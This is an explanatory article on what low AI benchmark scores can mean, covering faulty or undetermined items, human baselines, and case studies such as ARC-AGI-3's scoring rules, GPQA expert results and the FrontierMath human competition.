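# Low benchmark scores: model limitations, hard problems, and what human baselines can tell us

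## What can a low benchmark score mean?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure and compare what AI systems can do. A low score may mean that the system lacks the ability being tested, or that the questions are very hard, wrongly marked or unanswerable for anyone. Giving the same questions to people is one way to find out which.

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, after much faster gains earlier. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures reflected the limits of the models or properties of the dataset. After an audit, the company concluded that flawed tests caused many of the failures. It reached a similar conclusion after a later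 audit of a successor benchmark, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

It makes sense that the question of wrong answer keys came up late, because they account for a larger share of a model's failures as its score rises. Suppose 5 of a benchmark's 100 questions have wrong answer keys, and every model fails those five. They make up a tenth of the failures for a model that scores 50% and half for one that scores 90%.

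### The basic terms

An item is one question, task or puzzle in a benchmark, scored on its own. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, each item gives the model a written description of a software problem and the project's code. The model changes the code, and it passes the item only if the changed program passes every test in a set the model never sees. In the simplest case, the benchmark score is the share of items the model gets right.

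*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. The tester observes whether the answers match and infers from that how well the model reasons, so a low score supports a conclusion about reasoning only as far as the task and the metric measure it.

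The chance level is the score a system would get without any of the ability being tested. On four-option multiple choice it is 25%. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of such items and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 40% corresponds to knowing only a fifth of them. Sometimes the chance level is less obvious. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a program returning only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents (systems that act through tools). It beat an agent built on the model GPT-4o, because some tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and doing nothing counted as a correct refusal.

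A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people, the panel, on the same items under stated conditions. The number means little without the group and the conditions. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark on building financial spreadsheets, gives no human baseline because the pass rate would depend on the modelers' experience, their time, and whether anyone reviewed their work before grading, and none of these has a standard setting. Many other benchmarks also lack human baselines. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 32.4% of the articles compared results with a human baseline, and *HumanVQA* (2026) found human baselines in 49 of the 101 reports on vision benchmarks it audited.

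### Five causes of a failed item

Suppose a model gets a single item wrong. At least five things can have happened (the examples are invented).

A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability being tested. Suppose a model is asked to count the days from 3 March to 19 April and answers 45. The right answer is 47, which an adult with a calendar can find in a minute.

The item may be sound but hard for any solver. For example, a chess endgame may have only one winning move, which works only if the player follows it with forty more accurate moves. Exhaustive computer tables prove which move is correct, but hardly any player would find it during a game.

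The item may be faulty. If its question, answer key or grading is wrong, correct work may receive no credit. For example, suppose a question asks for the area of a floor that measures 7 metres by 8. If the answer key lists 54 square metres, a model that correctly answers 56 loses the point.

An item may also be undetermined, meaning that its text doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer. Suppose an item gives the facts that Tom is taller than Ann and Ben is taller than Ann, then asks who is tallest. The answer in the key, Tom, is true of the real people the author had in mind. But the text gives no way to tell whether Tom or Ben is taller, so even an ideal solver would get it wrong half the time.

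Finally, the model may not have been given everything it needed. For example, the task might be to add up a column of 900 figures, but the harness (the software around the model, which sets its prompts, memory, tools and number of attempts) passes on only the first 500 rows. Nothing is wrong with the item itself, and the same model might well succeed if it had the whole file.

Published terms can combine categories that this list separates. *MMGist* (2026), for example, uses "pseudo-hard" for items that models fail because of defects in the item, including both ambiguous questions and scoring rules that reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Separating these defects is useful because correcting the answer key repairs a faulty item, but an undetermined item needs more information.

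An undetermined item can be hard to tell apart from a test that withholds something, since in both cases a fact never reaches the model. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), an essay drawn from work on the command-line benchmark Terminal Bench, suggests checking for both by supplying the disputed fact and running the task again. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, it was testing a one-sentence fact that the model did not have.

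Zhu and colleagues give two conditions under which a failure shows a missing ability. A solver must be able to complete the task if and only if it has the ability, and the grade must correctly indicate whether the solver completed the task. When both hold, a failing grade means that the solver did not complete the task and therefore lacks the ability. Faulty items, undetermined items and withheld information each violate one of these conditions, but difficulty alone does not.

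### Hard for whom?

When a model fails an item, it can be true both that the model can't do it and that the item is hard, though people often use the second to excuse the first. Difficulty is always relative to a group of solvers, so any definition of it has to name one. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) ranks items by the probability that a competent human expert would answer correctly at the first attempt. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which argues for releasing item-level results, uses the average share of the maximum score that models earn on the item. The two measures can disagree. Under the model-based measure, an item with a wrong answer key also appears to be one of the hardest in the benchmark, because nearly every model fails it.

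A low score can reflect both hard problems and a limited model, as a test of research mathematics from October 2026 shows. First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten problems, all with known solutions of at most 12 pages, and had thirty experts grade the results. A system called ProofCouncil solved nine. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model on which ProofCouncil runs, solved seven when the testers queried it directly. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none, and every one of its submissions had major errors. The problems were demanding, but they were sound, since at least one system solved each of them, so the score of zero still shows a limitation of the system that received it. The gap between seven and nine came from ProofCouncil's harness, with about fifty times the spending, since the underlying model was the same.

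### Three senses of "intrinsically hard"

When someone defends a low score by calling the items intrinsically hard, the phrase can mean three quite different things.

A low score can mean that every solver so far has failed, which may change as models improve. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had a best score of about 5% at its launch in July 2025. By September 2026, AI systems had solved every problem in it at least once, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI (量子位). So the low early scores reflected the models of the time. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures that no human or machine had settled as of August 2026. Of the five models tested, at up to $300 per problem, the best scored 3% and the others zero. By 29 October, the running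 list on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page showed 17 of the 68 as solved.

A low score can also mean that the information given does not settle the answer, as with Tom and Ben. A stronger solver gains nothing here, because only another fact would help. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025), a statistical analysis of existing benchmarks, found that scientific benchmarks have widespread underspecified or overly broad questions for which even a strong model cannot determine a clear answer.

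A low score can also mean that the task is provably impossible. The best-known case is in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study that tested reasoning models on puzzles of growing size. In one puzzle, *n* actors and their *n* agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is present. From four pairs upward, the boat held three people, which is too few for six or more pairs to cross. *River Crossing Problems* (2018) proves this for the closely related puzzle of missionaries and cannibals. That puzzle has a looser rule, so the impossibility carries over to the actors and agents.

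A smaller case shows how such a proof can work. With four pairs and a two-seat boat, the missionaries puzzle has 26 permitted arrangements of people and boat. If we link arrangements that are one crossing apart, they form six separate groups, four with one arrangement each and two with eleven each. The start and finish are in different groups of eleven, so no sequence of crossings leads from one to the other.

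The Apple study scored the impossible crossings as failures, and *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected to this. In the terms used here, those items were faulty, since the one correct response, that no solution exists, could earn no credit. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, ran only solvable versions on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model reliably took 100 pairs across, but in a four-seat boat, which makes the puzzle much easier. It did worst with four and five pairs in a three-seat boat, where solutions exist but are scarce. On another of Apple's puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, it still failed at around eight disks, even when the testers let it proceed a few moves at a time. The Apple study had therefore mixed impossible items with items that exposed a real limit, and its scores did not distinguish between them.

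We can't always tell which of these senses applies to an unsolved item. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the makers of FrontierMath: Open Problems, another Epoch AI benchmark, estimate that 10–40% of its problems have no solution of the required form. Until someone proves that a particular problem has no such solution, we can't distinguish it from one that is merely very hard.

### A person and a model on the same item

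Human results narrow the causes down. For one item, one person and one model there are four possible outcomes.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | No failure to explain. The item is very probably solvable. | The model lacks the ability, on an easy item or a demanding one; or the test withheld something from the model that the person had. Less likely: the grading rejected a correct answer from the model, or the item is undetermined and the person guessed well. |
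| **Person wrong** | The item is probably solvable, and the person's failure is the one to explain: missing ability, a demanding item, or too little time or information. The model may also have guessed, or have met the answer in training. | All five causes remain open. |

An item is solvable if at least one person or system can get it right from the information given. One honest success is enough to show this, which is why the top right cell is so informative. When the person and the model both fail, we learn very little, because both may lack the ability, or both may have answered correctly and been marked wrong because the answer key is wrong.

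The table has to be filled in item by item, because the same total scores can be consistent with opposite conclusions. For example, a person and a model might each score 60% on ten items. If they failed the same four, the top right cell is empty because the person solved none of the items that the model failed. But if the person solved items 1 to 6 and the model solved items 5 to 10, the person solved all four items that the model failed.

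Psychologists and vision researchers have a measure for this, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) named error consistency. It starts from how often two solvers agree (both right or both wrong) and corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If the solvers' accuracies are *m* and *p* and their errors are unrelated, they agree on a share *mp* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*) of the items, which is 52% when both score 60%. Error consistency is the observed agreement minus this figure, divided by one minus this figure. It equals 1 when the two fail exactly the same items and 0 when their errors are unrelated, and in the example with items 1 to 6 and 5 to 10 it is about −0.67. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, stresses that accuracy and error consistency can vary independently. Raw agreement is a poor substitute because two solvers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on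 about 90% of items even if their errors are unrelated.

Few studies publish a completed table of human and model results. *StateSight* (Lin, 2026) gives one for 30 adults and two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 60 picture puzzles about folded cubes, block towers and connected squares. At least 80% of the adults solved 19 of the puzzles, and both models missed 5 of those. Fewer than 70% of the adults solved another 22, and both models missed 16 of those. On the remaining 19, the adults' success rate was between 70% and 80%.

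The five items are the natural place to look for a missing ability, and an error in the answer key is unlikely because a program computed the answers. But Lin ran both models with reasoning turned off and a short output limit, and ran GPT-5.5 with low image detail. The adults could zoom in and take as long as they liked, so the models may have failed because of the test conditions. The sixteen items are harder to interpret because "fewer than 70%" can still mean that two in three adults answered correctly. Such an item would be solvable and, for most of the panel, would belong in the top right cell of the table.

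## What does it show when people solve the items a model fails?

Since one honest success is enough to show that an item is solvable, a model's failure on the same item must come from the model or from the way its testers ran it. Getting from a person's success to a missing ability in the model takes five steps:

1. A person answers the item, and the benchmark's own grading accepts the answer.
2. The person worked from the information in the item, and neither luck nor outside knowledge supplied the answer.
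3. The information is therefore enough to reach an answer that the grading accepts, so the item is solvable.
4. The model received the same information, in a form it could use and with a fair chance to act on it.
5. The model therefore failed because it lacks an ability that the item requires.

Steps 1 to 3 are only about the item, so no model's result can disprove them. Step 4 is about the test. If that step is false, step 5 doesn't follow, and we know only that something went wrong with the model or the test.

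Step 2 is weak because people can get an item right by luck. Suppose a four-option question contains no usable information and ten people guess. The chance that at least two of them pick the keyed answer is 76%, so a rule that accepts any item solved by two people in ten would usually accept this one. A single success is far better evidence on an item that nobody could guess, such as a chess win that takes forty accurate moves.

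Even when every step is correct, we don't learn how many people can solve the item, since one success among a thousand people would prove the same thing. We also don't learn which ability the model lacks. In 2026, both gaps caused confusion about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark whose makers tested hundreds of people.

### The ARC-AGI-3 human study

ARC-AGI-3, made by the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of 135 small puzzle games called environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player is not told the rules or the goal, so they have to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, then carry that knowledge through at least six levels of rising difficulty. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so general knowledge is of little use.

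ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public, who attended 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize paid participants about $130 for attending and $5 for each environment they finished. Participants had never seen the environments and had one attempt at each, though they could restart the current level. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), adds that the testers prompted participants to stop after 20 minutes and cut them off at 30. Half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes.

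ARC Prize says that people and models had identical information. Both received the same short prompt and a list of the available actions, and the testers told neither that this was an ARC test. However, people saw a coloured picture on a screen, while models read the same 4,096 cells as numbers. This satisfies step 4 as far as the information itself goes, but the models may not have been able to use it as well as people could.

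People could not plausibly finish an environment by luck. The makers required that a program making up to a million random moves never finish any level after the first. First levels are easier by design, and in the game ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries.

### Why every environment is solvable

An environment could enter the benchmark only if at least two people, playing independently, had finished all its levels. When fewer did, the developers watched recordings to see where players got stuck, then revised the environment or dropped it. The *ARC-AGI-3* report says that 486 people (458 in the other account of the study) made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate environments. About a third of the candidates ended up in the benchmark. The developers may have dropped some for other reasons, such as resembling an existing game.

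The finding that people can solve 100% of the environments is therefore partly a result of selection. If the designers had made much harder games, fewer would have survived the testing, and the figure would still have been 100%. Two people finished each remaining environment, so all of them are solvable, but the 100% figure doesn't measure how easy the games are for people.

Requiring only two players to finish a game also allows some very hard games into the benchmark. If only one person in ten can finish a game, the chance that at least two of ten players finish it is about 26%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, makes the same point about the previous benchmark in the series. ARC-AGI-2's listed human score of 100% also meant that at least two people had solved each task, or at least part of it. On the 120 tasks used to rank AI systems, an average of about 4.8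 people succeeded out of the nine or ten who tried each task, so the post puts the average person's score at 53% or lower. For ARC-AGI-1, by contrast, the listed human score of 98% came from one person who had attempted all 100 tasks.

### How often one person finishes a game

For each of the 25 public environments, ARC Prize published how many people played and how many finished. In total, 145 of the 342 plays (42%) were complete solves. One game, lp85, accounts for 54 of the plays, and without it the rate is 45%.

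All ten players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35 and 2 of 12 finished sp80. In 15 of the 25 public environments, most of the people who tried did not finish. The makers chose these environments to be accessible and describe the 110 private ones as significantly harder for both people and AI.

Finishing a whole environment is a strict standard, though, and many players came close. In bp35, which has nine levels, only two players got to the end, but the ten best players completed 77 of a possible 90 levels. Across the public set, players completed 1,614 levels, according to the technical report. That is a little under two thirds of the about 2,540 levels they would have completed if every player had finished every game.

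Some players may also have given up on games they could have won. They had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 for each win, which gave them a reason to leave a hard game and try another. The testers saw a few people rush through the games this way and excluded their sessions, but everyone else had the same incentive. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 minutes for successful attempts.

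The 42% figure, the launch headline and the technical report's scores can all be true because they count different things. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published on 25 March, put humans at 100% and frontier AI at 0.26%. The technical report lists four models' scores on the semi-private set, which is hidden from the public but used to test models through their companies' interfaces. Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, and Grok-4.20 lowest, at 0.10%.

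| Figure | What it counts | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| People, 100% | Environments that at least two people finished | All 135 |
| People, 42% | Plays in which one person finished every level | 25 public |
| AI, below 1% | Levels that a model finished, with a deduction for extra actions | 55 semi-private |

The 100% is the panel's combined score, which a panel can reach even if no member could solve every item alone. The model is scored only on its own answers, so to compare it with a person, we would need a typical individual's score under the same rules.

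### How the score works

The score depends on how many actions a model needs as well as on whether it finishes. For each level, let *h* be the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* the number the model took. An action is a move that affects the game, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves at no cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for a completed level as

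(*h* / *a*)²

with a maximum of 1.15. A level that the model does not complete scores zero. Within an environment, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, and the environment's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average over all environments.

The makers wanted to penalise models that try moves blindly until something works. They adapted the idea from a robot navigation measure that gives more credit for reaching a goal by a short path. They also thought half credit would be too generous for a model that used twice as many actions as a person, so they squared the ratio of human actions to model actions.

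Squaring has a large effect on the score. A model that finishes every level with twice the human number of actions scores 25%, and one that takes three times as many scores about 11%, although both have won every game. In an environment with seven levels, a model that completes the first two with exactly the human number of actions and then gets stuck scores 3/28, which is also about 11%. Since a model that wins every game can score about the same as one that never gets past level 2, anyone who wants to know whether the items went unsolved has to look at the levels completed.

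The launch scores are too low for slowness alone to explain them. To save money, the testers stop a model once it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level. A level completed at that limit scores (1/5)², or 4%, so a model that finished every level would score at least 4% under the current rule. The launch rule used a faster player as the baseline, which lowers this minimum, but it would fall below 0.5% only if the median player typically needed nearly three times as many actions as the faster one. The models must therefore have left nearly all the levels unfinished. A model that completes only the first level of a seven-level game, using about 2.7 times the human actions, scores 0.5%.

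### Which player sets the human baseline?

According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline for each level at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. Leaving out the best player was meant to exclude freak performances while keeping a realistic standard of competent play. Critics objected that the second-best player is still much better than an ordinary one, so a model could play as well as most people and score far below 100%. Suppose a typical person finishes 60% of the levels and needs one and a half times as many actions as the second-best player. Ignoring the weights, that person would score 0.6 × (1/1.5)², or about 27%.

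ARC Prize changed the rule on 14 April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The baseline is now the median player among those who completed the level, or the slower of the middle two when the number of players is even. The foundation said that a strict baseline could punish a player for one unlucky move, because in at least one level an early choice that the player had no way of judging could rule out the shortest solution. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 1 to 1.15, so that one poor level would matter less to someone who had done well on the others.

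Suppose four people complete a level in 20, 24, 36 and 60 actions, and a model takes 72. The old rule sets the baseline at 24 and gives the model a score of 11%, while the new rule sets it at 36 and gives 25%. ARC Prize reports that the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point for people and AI alike.

The effect may be small partly because the two rules often pick the same player. When only two or three people complete a level, the median under ARC Prize's definition is the second-best. In the published data, this happens on the final level, which carries the most weight, in five of the 25 public games (bp35, g50t, ka59, sp80 and su15).

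The new baseline also leaves out everyone who failed. *momom2's shortform*, a forum post written after the change, objects that ARC Prize sets the human score at 100% without calculating the average person's score, while the squared formula penalizes any model that falls short of that baseline. From the published graphs, momom2 guesses that the human average is between 40% and 80%.

We can check this guess against the five public games that had exactly ten players, because the published table lists how far every player got in those games. A player's score can be no higher than the weighted share of levels they completed, and extra actions can only lower it.

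| Game | Players who finished, of 10 | Highest possible average score |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 100% |
| ar25 | 5 | 74% |
| vc33 | 6 | 71% |
| ft09 | 4 | 46% |
| ka59 | 3 | 44% |

The average of the five limits is 67%. The true average must be lower, because about half of the players who complete a level need more actions than the median. So momom2 is right that an ordinary person would score well below 100%. But a fairer human figure of perhaps 50% would still have been about a hundred times the best launch score, so the formula did not create the gap between people and models in March 2026.

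### Which ability was missing?

People had shown that the environments were solvable, so a better model or a better test could in principle close the gap, and it closed within six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. With the second harness, it needed fewer actions than the median player on 96% of the levels. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% by December.

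Some of the earlier failures came from the test. Eight of 11 people finished the game cd82, while no frontier model got past its first level under the official harness. But GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels in a different harness, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It would therefore have been wrong to infer from the eight human successes that this model lacked an ability the game requires.

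If a model does lack an ability, human success doesn't show which one, because a person who wins a game has used every ability it requires. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test four: exploring, working out the rules, choosing a goal, and planning and carrying out the moves. A player must first recognise the objects on the grid, and researchers disagree about whether models fail at that point.

The *ARC-AGI-3* report argues that perception is not what limits models' performance. It cites Opus 4.6, whose score on a version of the game tr87 rose from 0% to 97.1% with a harness from researchers at Duke University, even though the model still read the same grid. However, the harness let the model write programs to retrieve and transform what it had seen. Those programs may have handled some of the perception, so the result doesn't settle whether perception is a limit.

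*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues the opposite, that perception rather than planning determines how well a system does. Its agent, SARBLOH, completed 143 of the 183 levels in the public games. On those 143, it used a median of 0.77 times as many actions as the human baseline, and it matched or beat the baseline on two thirds of them. An agent that plays this efficiently once it understands a level is probably not limited by planning. But it might fail to understand the other levels because it misread the grid or because it never tried the move that would have revealed the rule, and people's success on those levels doesn't show which.

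## What does it show when people fail the items too?

However many people fail an item, it may still be solvable, because the next person to try might succeed, and one success is enough to prove it. When people and a model both fail, the scores alone don't show whether the item is demanding, faulty or undetermined, or whether the people tested lacked the right training or ran out of time.

How much we learn when everyone on a panel fails an item depends on how good the panel is. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 items have wrong answer keys, and three people try every item. If each person solves 80% of the sound items and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail a given sound item is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Nobody gets credit for the 10 faulty items, and on average all three fail fewer than one of the 90 sound items. An item that all three fail is therefore very probably faulty.

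If each person instead solves only 10% of the sound items, all three fail a given sound item 73% of the time, so about 66 sound items go unsolved along with the 10 faulty ones. Only about 13% of the unsolved items are then faulty. Benchmarks meant to be hard for experts are closer to this second case. People also tend to fail the same hard items, so even a strong panel leaves more sound items unsolved than the first calculation gives.

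### How capable people come to fail

People miss even very easy items. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Four people attempted each of 315 draft questions with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and 80.3% of their answers were right. A reviewer then checked the wrong answers to separate human mistakes from ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys.

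On the 136 questions that the researchers kept, people gave 50 wrong answers out of 544, and the reviewer attributed all 50 to mistakes by the person answering. The researchers had already removed the questions they found to be ambiguous or wrongly keyed, so we would expect few errors from other causes. At least three of the four people solved each question, typically in about a minute. If only one person had answered each question, about one question in eleven would have looked like one that people can't solve.

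People fail much more often on long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study from the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at short tasks (95%) and 286 of 558 attempts at longer ones (51%). At that rate, two independent attempts at the same long task would both fail about a quarter of the time, even if none of the tasks were flawed.

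Some of people's failures come from the test conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires testers who include a human baseline to state at least how much time people had and what resources they could use. Its stated reason is that testers can underestimate people, just as they can underestimate models, if they don't provide enough time, suitable tools or a good incentive.

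*FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on sensor data from industrial robots, shows how hard it can be to choose between these explanations. A robotics expert, who was allowed any tools except language models, answered a sample of 60 items. On questions about what the robot was doing, the expert scored 0.962 out of 1, against 0.712 for the best model. On questions about the effects of an event, the scores were 0.980 and 0.662. The expert's scores show that the data contained the information the models failed to extract.

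Third-level items require predicting what a sensor would have shown if, for example, someone had set the robot's payload wrongly at an earlier moment. The expert scored only 0.625, and at least one model did better. The benchmark's makers blame a lack of good tools for this kind of prediction rather than defective items, but they acknowledge that the answers at this level are approximate. Since they can't rewind a physical robot, they repeated each task three to five times with the fault added and kept the run whose beginning most resembled the original. An expert who worked out exactly what would have happened in the original run could therefore still disagree with the answer key. Poor tools, hard questions and an inexact key would all produce a score like 0.625, and with only one expert, we can't rule out that another would have done better.

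### GPQA and the effect of expertise

Testing both experts and skilled people from other fields can remove some of this uncertainty. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which David Rein and seven colleagues published in 2023. According to labindex, an online index of AI benchmarks, experts in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access.

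The second group were able people with full access to the web, and they scored only nine points above the 25% expected from guessing. If only they had taken the test, it would have been reasonable to suspect that many of the questions were unanswerable.

The experts' results make that explanation much less likely. A wrong answer key lowers an expert's score at least as much as a guesser's, so faulty questions would narrow the gap between the groups. The experts' 31-point lead must therefore come mainly from their knowledge. If we assume that people guess whenever they don't know the answer, we can use the formula for chance level to calculate the share of answers each group knew.

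| Who answered | Questions | Score | Share known, if the rest were guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts with web access | Full set | 34% | 12% |
| Experts | Full set | 65% | 53% |
| Experts, clear mistakes discounted | Full set | 74% | 65% |
| Experts | Diamond subset | 81% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Diamond subset | 96% | 95% |

The gap is evidence about the questions as a group, so any single question could still be faulty. Experts got 35% of the questions wrong, and their own clear mistakes explain nine of those percentage points. The other 26 could come from questions that were too hard, outside the expert's specialism, or faulty.

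Model developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Rein and colleagues chose these questions mainly because experts agreed with the key and most non-experts got them wrong. This selection also raises the experts' score. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists the figures of 65% and 34% next to the model scores on Diamond, but those two figures are for the full set. The expert score to compare with the models' scores is 81.3%, which labindex gives for Diamond itself. Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI reports 96.0%.

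The model failed to match the key on about 4% of Diamond, while experts missed about 19%. Even if the experts missed every question that the model missed, that leaves about 15% of the set, equivalent to about 30 of the 198 questions, where the experts were marked wrong and the model gave the keyed answer. If the model worked those answers out, the questions were solvable, and the experts missed them through lack of knowledge or care.

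However, the questions have been public since 2023, so the model may have been trained on some of the answers. According to labindex, Epoch AI estimated that about 8% of Diamond may be invalid. If so, a model that scores 96% is matching the answer key on some doubtful questions, whether from memory, by luck or by guessing what the question's writer intended.

### The FrontierMath competition

FrontierMath is harder to interpret, because even the experts failed most of it. In 2025, Epoch AI held a competition at MIT to get a human baseline for the benchmark. About forty people, roughly half of them exceptional mathematics undergraduates and half subject experts, competed in eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems, and could search the internet and write code but not use generative AI. The winning team received $1,000, with smaller prizes for second and third place.

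The average team solved 19% of the problems, and most teams scored between 13% and 26%. Between them, the teams solved eight problems (about 35%). OpenAI's o4-mini, the leading model on FrontierMath at the time, solved five (22%), all of which at least one team had also solved. Neither the model nor any of the eight teams solved the remaining fifteen problems.

Epoch AI estimated human performance on the competition problems at around 20–30%, between the teams' average and their combined score. It considered the average too low because no team had an expert in all four of the advanced subjects (topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory), and the combined score too high because it allowed people up to eight attempts at each problem while the model had one.

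The competition was also harder than the full benchmark, since 70% of its problems were research-level, compared with 40% of the benchmark's. When Epoch AI reweighted the results to match the benchmark's mix, the average team's score rose to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. Epoch AI based its overall estimate of 30–50% on these two figures.

Epoch AI had doubts about this correction. It gives o4-mini about 37%, but the model had scored 19% on the full benchmark. The easier problems in the competition may have been easier than others in the same tier. There were also very few of them. Three graduate-level problems represented 40% of the benchmark, so solving one more or one fewer would change the corrected score by 13 points.

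Lack of time is one plausible reason nobody solved the other fifteen. If the members of a team divided the problems among themselves, each problem got a little under an hour of one person's time. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. The teams may well have failed problems that some of their members could have solved in a week.

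Some of the fifteen were probably faulty as well. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, which supplied the competition's problems, and removed another five. Not every error changes the answer, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page had reported in May that a review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. At that rate, about eight of the 23 competition problems would have been faulty. Nearly all of them would be among the fifteen that nobody solved, since a team can match a wrong answer key only by luck or by making the same mistake as the key's author.

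Leaving out eight such problems would raise the average team's score from 19% to about 29%, and the combined score from 35% to 53%. The real effect may have been smaller, because Epoch AI chose competition problems that needed less background knowledge, and those may have contained fewer errors. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, by backlist, reports that the corrections raised models' scores and left their ranking much the same. Corrections would probably raise the human scores too, since people also lose credit for correct answers when the answer key is wrong.

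All the models had also failed many of these problems. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math* page, as of October 2025 models had collectively solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once, and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI judged that less than 70% were within reach of the models of that time. About a third of the problems had fatal errors, so many that seemed out of reach may have had wrong answers in the key.

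By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version of Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which matches solving 40 of the tier's 41 private problems. No human team has attempted Tier 4, so there is no score for direct comparison. But Tier 4 is harder than any of the tiers in the competition, where gifted mathematicians collectively solved about a third of the problems. Within about a year, the human range of 30–50% had proved a very poor guide to how far models could go.

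### Problems that no person had solved

Open problems in mathematics are the extreme case, because everyone who has tried to solve them has failed. They have no answer key, so these failures can't be blamed on errors in the key, as low scores often are. Instead, a program such as Lean can check a proof line by line.

Christopher Sogge posed the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves focus, in 1991. A wave can become extremely concentrated, but according to the conjecture this lasts only a very short time, so the wave is usually far less concentrated than at its most concentrated moment. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and that OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in every dimension on 18 October 2026. According to the article, the key step was a new auxiliary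 equation, and a Lean version of the proof followed the next day.

Nothing about the general conjecture prevented a solver from finding the proof, although the problem was certainly very hard for people, and for 35 years they had good grounds for calling it intrinsically hard.

In other cases, people may not have tried enough. In the 1970s, several mathematicians conjectured that almost any network of points and lines can be covered by loops so that each line belongs to exactly two of them. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found a short proof that mostly combined existing methods. The model was instructed to work for at least eight hours before giving up. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, suggests that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. If so, a problem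 can stay open for fifty years without getting nearly that much serious effort. Nobody knows how many people tried an open problem or for how long, whereas a human baseline has a known panel and time limit.

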